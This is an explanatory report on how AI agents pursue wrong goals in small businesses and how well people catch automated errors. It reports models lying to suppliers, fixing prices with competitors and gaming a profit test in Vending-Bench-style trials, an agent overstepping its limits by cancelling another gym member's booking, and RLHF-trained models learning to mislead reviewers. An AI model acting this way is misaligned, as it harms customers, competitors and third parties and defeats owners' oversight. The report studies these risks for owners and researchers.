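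The agent's messages to competitors are the record that would reveal price-fixing. After one price-fixing agreement, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. An owner might notice the increase, but on its own it would look like ordinary, fairly successful pricing.

### How far to trust a simulation

Not every model behaved like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception in Opus 4.8, and less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude. It beat Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds, using what Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) called clean tactics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, publicized the win. He has an interest in promoting it, but Andon Labs' own findings agree with his account.

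Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though apparently not because it was honest. It paid too much, left its machine half empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". An owner comparing the two on profit would still have chosen Opus 4.7, even though it lied.

Newer models don't reliably behave better. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7, Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement, and Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices but still lied. GPT-6 Sol was the first of OpenAI's GPT models that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. When a vendor switches the model behind a tool, the tool's behavior changes too, and the owner may not hear about the change.

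Opus 5 did better in Anthropic's own tests. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic announced the model in July, it said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both results can be true, because a model can deceive less than its predecessors across a wide range of tests and still deceive when its only instruction is to make money and cheating has no consequences for it.

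The instruction is the best reason to be careful with these results, because no sensible owner tells an employee that only the bank balance counts. According to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*, the instructions in at least one earlier version of the contest also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. That was true, so it might behave differently in a shop with real customers. But an agent that mistakes a real shop for a simulation might treat its customers as Fable 5 treated the simulated ones.

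The results therefore don't show how often lying or price-fixing happens in real small firms, where both are probably much less common. But the mechanism carries over, because owners do give tools narrow targets, such as fewer open complaints or a higher margin, and leave out the rules that any employee would take for granted.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes a later test with real money, in which three models each started five real businesses and tried to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account and no human help, and had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. All 15 lost money. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date. An owner would be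 unlikely to discover the false dates, because they appear only on a form that another company holds.

GPT-6.2 Astra won with the smallest loss, an average of $89 per business, but it didn't make a single sale. It spent little on advertising and applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Astra broke no rules and came closest to the goal, but business owners want sales. In this case an owner would notice the problem straight away from the sales record, though the profit ranking alone would have put Astra first.

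### The gym that did not own the agent

A small firm can also be affected by someone else's AI tool pursuing the wrong goal. Earlier in 2026 Andrew, a Melbourne man who works for a company that sells AI, tried to get into a popular morning class at his gym using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on its user's behalf, running Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list and casually asked whether the agent could move him to the top, according to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

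Within minutes the agent had found two flaws in the gym's booking software. It could reserve classes far earlier than the gym allowed, months earlier according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026). The software also didn't check whether a person cancelling a place had the right to do so. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the member at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up from fourth to third.

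Andrew was horrified and told the agent to undo the removal. It couldn't, because the software did check permissions when somebody joined a waiting list, so only the removed member could rejoin, and only at the back. The agent apologised and said it should have run a simulated test. Andrew then had it write to the booking software's supplier to describe the flaw.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves the objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. This case is a little less clear, because Andrew did ask to go to the top of a list, which meant passing the people ahead of him. He probably expected the agent either to find a legitimate way or to say that there wasn't one. He left out the limits,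 as people often do, because they seemed too obvious to mention.

The gym was in a worse position than any owner considered so far, because it had not chosen the agent, could not see its instructions and could not switch it to a mode that asks for approval. It is also not settled who would be legally responsible. Nothing looked wrong from the front desk, since the class was full and names drop off the waiting list every day. The removed member might have complained, but would more likely have blamed a glitch or their own memory.

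A log of which account made each cancellation could have revealed the problem by showing one member's account cancelling another member's place, which should never happen. A gym owner needs no technical knowledge to understand such an entry, but the booking software has to record it and somebody has to check the log. Instead, the problem came to light because the agent told Andrew what it had done and Andrew decided to pass it on. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, says many small businesses share the weakness. ASD advises organisations that develop software to scan it for flaws and to check users' identities properly. A gym that rents its booking system can't do much of this itself and has to rely on the supplier.

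### When the vendor gains from a different price

The wrong goal can also come from the vendor. A booking site or online marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale often offers to set the seller's prices. The company running the site wants the seller's revenue to be as high as possible because its fee is a share of that revenue, but the seller wants profit, which also depends on what each sale costs to deliver.

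Let *p* be the price, *q*(*p*) the number of sales at that price, *f* the site's share of the price and *c* the seller's cost per sale. The site earns *f* × *p* × *q*(*p*), while the seller earns ((1 − *f*) × *p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*). If *c* is zero, the same price is best for both. If *c* is above zero, the seller's best price is higher than the site's, because the seller saves *c* on each sale lost to a higher price.

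Suppose a host rents out a room through a site that takes 15%. Each night costs the host $40 in cleaning, laundry and wear, and the host gets 30 − *p*/10 bookings a month:

| | Best price for the site | Best price for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Price per night | $150 | $174 |
| Nights booked | 15 | 12.6 |
| Total revenue | $2,250 | $2,192 |
| Site's fee | $338 | $329 |
| Host's profit | $1,313 | $1,360 |

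The site's preferred price costs the host $47 a month and earns the site another $9. The host is unlikely to object, because the calendar is fuller and revenue is higher.

Airbnb's Smart Pricing, a real tool of this kind, automatically changes a listing's nightly price within a minimum and maximum that the host sets. *Customized Regression Model for Airbnb Dynamic Pricing* (Ye, Qian and colleagues, 2018) explains how Airbnb trained the model behind its price suggestions. For booked nights, training penalized the model for suggesting less than the guest had paid, or far more. For empty nights, it penalized the model for suggesting more than the host had asked, or far less. These rules sensibly push prices towards what guests will pay, but they don't include what a night costs the host. Airbnb could have left that cost out without intending any harm.

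Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, followed more than 9,000 listings in seven American cities. Hosts who adopted Smart Pricing charged 5.7% less on average and took in 8.6% more revenue, which implies about 15% more booked nights. A host who used to sell 100 nights at $100 would now sell about 115 nights at $94.30. Revenue would rise by about $860, or $57 per extra night, so the tool would raise the host's profit if each extra night cost less than that to provide.

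So the average host probably gained, despite the conflict of interest. Many hosts price badly on their own, and a tool with a slightly wrong goal can still set better prices than a person who is guessing. The hosts most likely to lose are those with high costs per night, such as someone who pays a cleaner $80 after every one-night stay. Airbnb's earnings page won't show that loss, because Airbnb doesn't know what the cleaner charges. To see it, the host needs to compare the earnings with a record of costs per booking, and can then set a minimum price that covers those costs.

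### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Some pricing tools may learn to avoid competing even though nobody has told them to and they never exchange a message. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program saw the previous round's prices, chose a new one, observed its profit and adjusted. The team scored the outcome as

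(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Each had learned that undercutting was unprofitable because it started a price war. The programs had never made an agreement, but they discouraged price cuts in much the same way a cartel does.

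These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take more than 270 years, so a shop's pricing tool would not learn it by trial and error in the shop. Language models may not need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running GPT-4 set prices in a similar market and reached levels well above the competitive price within a few hundred rounds. Small differences in the instructions affected how high prices went. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit charged more than agents told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and an owner could write either instruction without thinking of collusion.

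*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If it had simply been better at reading demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, so the result is less certain than it would be with a list of the software's customers.

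No record in the shop would show this happening. There would be no emails to competitors like those in Vending-Bench, and the tool's instructions may be only to maximise profit. A careful owner might notice that a product's price stayed up after its wholesale cost fell, but would probably count that as good news, since customers pay the difference. A German petrol station owner would have seen healthy profits in the station's own accounts. The researchers could see the pattern because stations there must report every price change to a public authority, which let them compare thousands of stations at once.

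## Do people catch the mistakes of automated systems they review?

People often miss these mistakes. In studies that deliberately give people wrong automated advice, they typically reject between a fifth and three-fifths of it. This share of errors caught is called the hit rate. A payroll run that waits for the owner's approval is safer than one that doesn't, but how much safer depends on the owner's hit rate.

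Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which researchers call commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although better information is at hand. The shop's owner would make this error by approving a bonus that Claude had entered twice, even though the correct bonus list was on the desk. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If Claude overlooks a missing clock punch, an owner who sees a short list of oddities may never open the timesheets. An approval step helps mainly against commission errors.

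### Students, pilots and a faulty flight aid

Much of the later research builds on *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same set-up and results in more detail. Eighty students steered a simple simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response and what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

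Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events on average, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. For both kinds of error, the correct information was on the screen in front of them.

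The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't. But the aid itself was right 88 times, so the students' oversight added almost nothing. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when its alerts and its instructions were each 94% reliable, so too much trust doesn't explain why they followed it when it was wrong.

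Professional pilots did no better in a related test. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before a simulated flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely signaled a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An owner may likewise be sincere but wrong about how carefully they check the payroll.

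In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821, with a focus on healthcare. They pooled the results that allowed a comparison and found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who is wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice.

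A second measure is how often people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reports that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's suggestion.

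These small percentages are shares of all cases, including many in which people could not have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, because the advice was right or they were wrong to begin with. They therefore don't show that people catch more than 90% of mistakes. Suppose the advice is wrong in a fifth of cases, and the person starts out right in 70% of those. A harmful switch is then possible in only 14% of all cases, so a switching rate of 7% would mean that people followed the wrong advice in half the cases where they had started out right.

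### Reviewing today's AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were about healthcare and only three were about finance. Most found that people followed wrong advice from AI, though a few found no such bias.

Some of the largest effects come from medical studies. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. More experienced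 radiologists were less likely to accept a suggested category that was too high, but were not clearly better at noticing what the AI had missed.

Bond and colleagues found much the same when 30 doctors read heart tracings. A wrong automated diagnosis cut the accuracy of doctors specialising in cardiology from 85% to 42%, and that of other doctors from 86% to 27%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, cites an experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions probably apply to an owner who bought an AI tool to save time.

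In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 participants answered short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they rejected it 20% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it.

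Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people stop reasoning and adopt the machine's answer as their own. That is probably part of the explanation. But people without the chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles, so many participants may have been unable to recognise a wrong answer. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on their knowledge as well as how carefully they look.

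Even experts trained to use AI can still miss its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Those averages cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with planted errors, the doctors got only about 60% of those right.

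### Is an owner more like an expert or a crowd worker?

Some experiments find little or no automation bias, and the reason may be who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In five of those that found it, the participants were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and earn more by finishing quickly. They were judging things in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, the participants were experts doing their own kind of work. Three other studies of such experts did find it, but the evidence was much weaker. (These subtotals don't quite add up, so the counts are approximate.)

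Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias could come from participants who had no reason to check properly. This is plausible, but the crowd workers also knew less about the subject and were often making predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The pilots and radiologists followed bad advice even in their own fields. Expertise and a personal stake probably reduce automation bias a good deal without removing it.

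Other contrary evidence comes from three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants saw a numerical prediction about each of several teachers. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the third experiment, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to computers in particular. But it doesn't show that they catch wrong predictions, since they may defer to human experts just as readily. An owner who used to approve a bookkeeper's work without checking it may do the same with Claude's.

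An owner checking the firm's own payroll is much more like the experts than the crowd workers. The owner knows the 12 employees and roughly what each one earns, and has to deal with any mistakes. Severino, the painting contractor who caught Claude estimating walls from the floor area, was an expert checking work in his own trade.

The same owner may review some tasks better than others. On an unfamiliar tax rule, the owner may be no better at catching a mistake than someone who couldn't have solved Shaw and Nave's puzzle alone. By the 400th customer reply of the month, the owner may be working much as a crowd worker does, just trying to finish. The experts in these experiments also had the evidence in front of them. A radiologist can look at the mammogram, but an owner who approves a four-line payroll recap isn't looking at the timesheets.

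### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening airport baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People seem to stop looking sooner when they keep finding nothing.

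Some of these misses happened because people pressed a key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted even with corrections in a harder search that resembled baggage screening. When errors are frequent, people may review more carefully. Goddard cites research suggesting that users become more vigilant and perform better when an aid is right less than about 70% of the time.

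Looking for a tool in a picture is not the same as reading a refund email, but the figures can illustrate what happens when a firm buys a better product. Suppose the owner reads all 7,200 replies a year and misses errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found:

| Replies the tool gets wrong | Errors a year | Share the owner misses | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 16% | 115 |
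| 1% | 72 | 30% | 22 |

The better tool is clearly preferable because far fewer errors reach customers. But the owner catches a smaller share of the errors it makes, and after weeks of good replies has little reason to suspect that any remain.

In the other experiments, the flight aid was wrong or silent in 12% of events, the suggestions given to radiologists were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. A good payroll tool would make errors much less often, so these experiments may overestimate the share of its errors that an owner would catch.

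### Approval as a habit

Users also get into the habit of saying yes when an agent asks for permission often. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic says people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and gives this as a reason to let an automated check handle more of the requests.

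The 93% figure does not show how many of those approvals were mistakes. If 93% of the requests were fine, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. But someone who approved every request without reading it would also be right 93% of the time, and would hardly notice they were doing the job badly. With 600 customer replies a month, the shop's owner would have about 20 to approve each day. If 1% of the replies were wrong, there would be a bad one about every five days, after roughly a hundred good ones.

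People also turn off the approvals. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which is sensible for a programmer. An owner who schedules a task to run overnight also stops approving each step, but isn't there to interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

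### Training on approval

Some wrong answers are convincing because of how developers train the models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If the raters can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training also rewards convincing wrong answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether people catch a language model's mistakes. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to win approval for answering questions about long passages and writing short programs, then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the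 programs. Without being told to deceive anyone, the models had learned to back wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

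Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programs that must pass a hidden set of tests, which rewards correct answers. This works less well for much of what a small firm needs, because a computer can check whether a column adds up but not whether a refusal was fair to the customer. Human judgement therefore probably still shapes how models write such replies.

### What raises the hit rate

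In most experiments, having the tool explain itself doesn't help people catch its errors. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but are often not enough to improve their decisions. In one experiment, heat maps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to make them overdiagnose. Complicated explanations can overload people, and very simple ones did the most to make people miss wrong advice. An explanation can also give people another reason to accept a wrong answer. For example, Claude might pair the wrong two payments and reassure the owner by noting that the amounts and dates agree.

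Reminding people to check an automated system has little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the flight aid alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect either. Teaching them about the two forms of automation bias worked better, and raised the share of wrong instructions they caught from 36% to 57%. But it didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to report.

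The evidence is mixed on whether making reviewers feel responsible helps them catch mistakes. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with AI, people checked more thoroughly after hearing about the errors the AI might make, but stressing their responsibility made no clear difference. Goddard cites two experiments in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. In a third, it had no effect, though people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Most owners presumably feel accountable for their employees' wages already, so reminding them may not help much.

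The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training suggest that general training in AI helps less than one might hope. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with a moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than those who knew very little or a great deal. A half-day workshop could easily put an owner in that middle group. Knowledge of the work itself seems to protect people better. Among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice.

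Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is one of the more promising changes. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think first, and found that, taken together, the three reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. People liked them less because they took more effort. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

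However, when Cabitza and colleagues compared deciding before and after seeing the AI's advice in medical diagnosis, seeing the advice first improved accuracy overall, although it also made wrong advice more influential. People who decided first sometimes stuck with their own mistakes. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where the owner's judgement is good, such as an estimate of Friday's total payroll, and less sense where the tool's judgement is better.

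The largest improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiments came from combining money with feedback. Participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

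The shop's owner has money at stake but rarely gets feedback on whether an approval was right, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one when the error causes no visible problem.

Slowing down may also help less than expected. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with a 30-second limit scored lower than people with unlimited time but followed wrong answers about as often. Among the pathologists Rosbach and colleagues studied, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

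### A range for the hit rate

These are the hit rates for wrong advice, counting a reviewer's correct final answer as a catch:

| Reviewers | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Puzzle-solvers using GPT-4o | 20% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Students with the flight aid | 35% |
| Puzzle-solvers with pay and feedback | 42% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Students taught about automation bias | 57% |
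| Doctors using ChatGPT | about 60% (estimated) |

It is therefore defensible to estimate that reviewers catch 20% to 60% of plausible errors when they see the tool's answer first. An owner checking the wages of people they know is probably in the upper half of that range, and could do better when an error is glaring, such as pay that is off by $300. It is safer to assume the lower half for unfamiliar tax rules and for the last replies in a long queue.

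At 85% accuracy, the shop's payroll would have 47 wrong pay amounts a year. An owner who caught 60% of them would miss about 19, and one who caught 20% would miss about 38.

None of these experiments tested owners reviewing their own books, so the range is an extrapolation. The experimenters also chose how hard the errors were to spot. Real errors include obvious ones, which would raise the hit rate, and $6.50 discrepancies that almost nobody would notice, which would lower it. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms. An owner who rejected every pay run would catch every error but leave 12 employees unpaid.

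An owner who misses a payroll error once is less likely to catch it the next time, because the wrong amount, once approved, becomes the figure to compare the next one with. By the third payday it looks normal. The owner's chance of noticing missing overtime within three pay periods is therefore lower than the 78% that a 40% hit rate would give if the checks were independent.

The range applies only to errors that somebody reviews, so it doesn't cover replies that the tool sends without an approval step.

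## What does a firm lose by having nobody who understands the tool?

A firm without technical staff loses much of its ability to explain a tool's mistakes and some of its ability to choose a good tool. It loses less of its ability to notice mistakes, because that depends mainly on knowing the work. But people who stop doing the work by hand can forget how to do it, and then they can't check the tool's work.

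### Why buying a product doesn't supply the knowledge to judge it

A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to judge, take in and use outside knowledge. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. The argument starts with individuals, who absorb a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have. Students who knew the programming language Pascal, for example, learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students with no programming experience. The earlier knowledge has to come from real effort and practice, not just brief exposure.

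In the same way, if nobody at a firm knows anything related to a new technology, nobody can interpret the early signs that it will work well or badly. Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to see what more of it would be worth. Suppose the shop's owner is comparing two payroll tools, and only the more expensive one shows which timesheet each total came from. An owner who has never had to trace a software error may see no reason to pay for that feature.

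Hiring a consultant solves only part of the problem, because some of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself and comes from working there. A consultant may know how AI agents fail but not that one employee earns a higher rate on Saturdays. Even a specialist on the staff can help only if the others know enough to understand the specialist's explanations.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about innovation and tested their theory on companies' research spending. A shop with 12 employees does no research, so applying the theory to oversight is an extrapolation. They also expected technology to spread faster when expertise is built into the product, so users don't need it, and they saw this as a benefit of user-friendly computers. An AI tool that takes instructions in plain English is an extreme example. The owner can start using it immediately, but being able to use it doesn't mean the owner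 can judge its output.

In *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), a study of how American firms took up business computing, Paul Attewell argued that firms put off running a complex technology themselves until they have the know-how. Meanwhile, other organisations appear that reduce the know-how a firm needs. For computing, these included service bureaus, which processed customers' data on their own machines. A firm could send a bureau its employees' hours and get back a finished payroll without employing anyone who understood computers. As computers became simpler, more firms brought the work in-house.

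Cohen and Levinthal expect firms with little absorptive capacity to look for alternatives only after a familiar measure, such as profit, gets worse. That would be too late for a shop whose AI reply tool wrongly refuses refunds, since the refusals raise profit. Attewell's theory suggests instead that the shop can manage without the know-how as long as an outside organisation has it and does the difficult part.

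With an AI subscription, the vendor runs the computers, as a service bureau did. But a payroll bureau took over a defined job, while the owner of an AI tool still has to define the job and judge whether the tool did it properly. Attewell's barrier also had a useful side effect, because a firm that had to learn about computers before running one knew something about them by the time it started. Plain-English tools let firms start without that delay, but firms then miss most of the learning too.

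### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

If prior knowledge matters this much, the same AI advice should help some owners more than others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya, mostly in food, clothing and farming. Their businesses made an average profit of about 20,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $140) a month.

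The researchers randomly gave 322 owners an AI adviser and the other 318 links to business training guides. Owners messaged the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers warned owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. They collected revenue and profit figures three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards, ending in November 2023.

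On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But owners whose businesses started below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because if the adviser had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, compared with about 7% for a difference as large as the gain.

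Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split between them to which suggestions they acted on. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked changes that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

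Cutting prices can be good advice for one business and terrible for another because their margins differ. If a seller keeps a share *m* of the price after costs and cuts the price by a share *d*, it must sell *m* ÷ (*m* − *d*) times as many items to make the same profit. A stall that cuts its prices by 10% must sell twice as much if its margin is 20%, but only 20% more if its margin is 60%. An owner who knows the margin and the customers can tell whether the cut is likely to pay without knowing anything about GPT-4.

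The researchers' explanation is plausible, but their data don't fully support it. When describing changes to their business, 41% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Yet 55% of stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned them, so discounts and advertising can't be harmful in themselves. Perhaps the weaker owners had thinner margins or chose worse discounts. The effects are also surprisingly large, given that the typical owner who used the adviser sent it only eight or nine messages.

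Otis and colleagues found no clear difference in gains between owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week, 36% of the total, and the others. In a later article, the researchers report that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Weekly use of ChatGPT is also a poor measure of technical knowledge, but the result fits the view that judging business advice depends more on knowing the business than on knowing the tool.

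On narrower tasks, AI often helps the weakest workers most. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, describes a customer-support team that started using AI. The least skilled staff resolved 30% more issues an hour, while the most skilled got only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) conclude from a randomised experiment that AI narrows the gap between more and less educated people in carrying out tasks, but that skills and education still affect how well people use it.

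The difference is probably that a support worker can often send a suggested reply with few changes, whereas an owner has to decide which suggestion fits the business. In the shop, AI might therefore help a new employee write a polite refusal but be less useful to a struggling owner setting the refund policy.

### When experienced accountants step in

Accountants have the domain knowledge that many owners lack, so their experience shows what that knowledge adds. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software. The software suggests a category for each transaction, with a confidence score that is its own estimate of how reliable the suggestion is.

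Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). They also used 12% more categories in their ledgers, which makes the books more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. The accountants weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so early adopters may already have been more productive. However, in a small randomised pilot from the same study, people with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

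More experienced accountants used AI slightly more for simple categorising (6% more per standard deviation of experience) and slightly less for accruals (3% less). Accruals record a cost in the month it belongs to, even if the bill hasn't arrived yet. These accountants seem to have given the tool more of the routine work and kept more of the difficult judgements for themselves.

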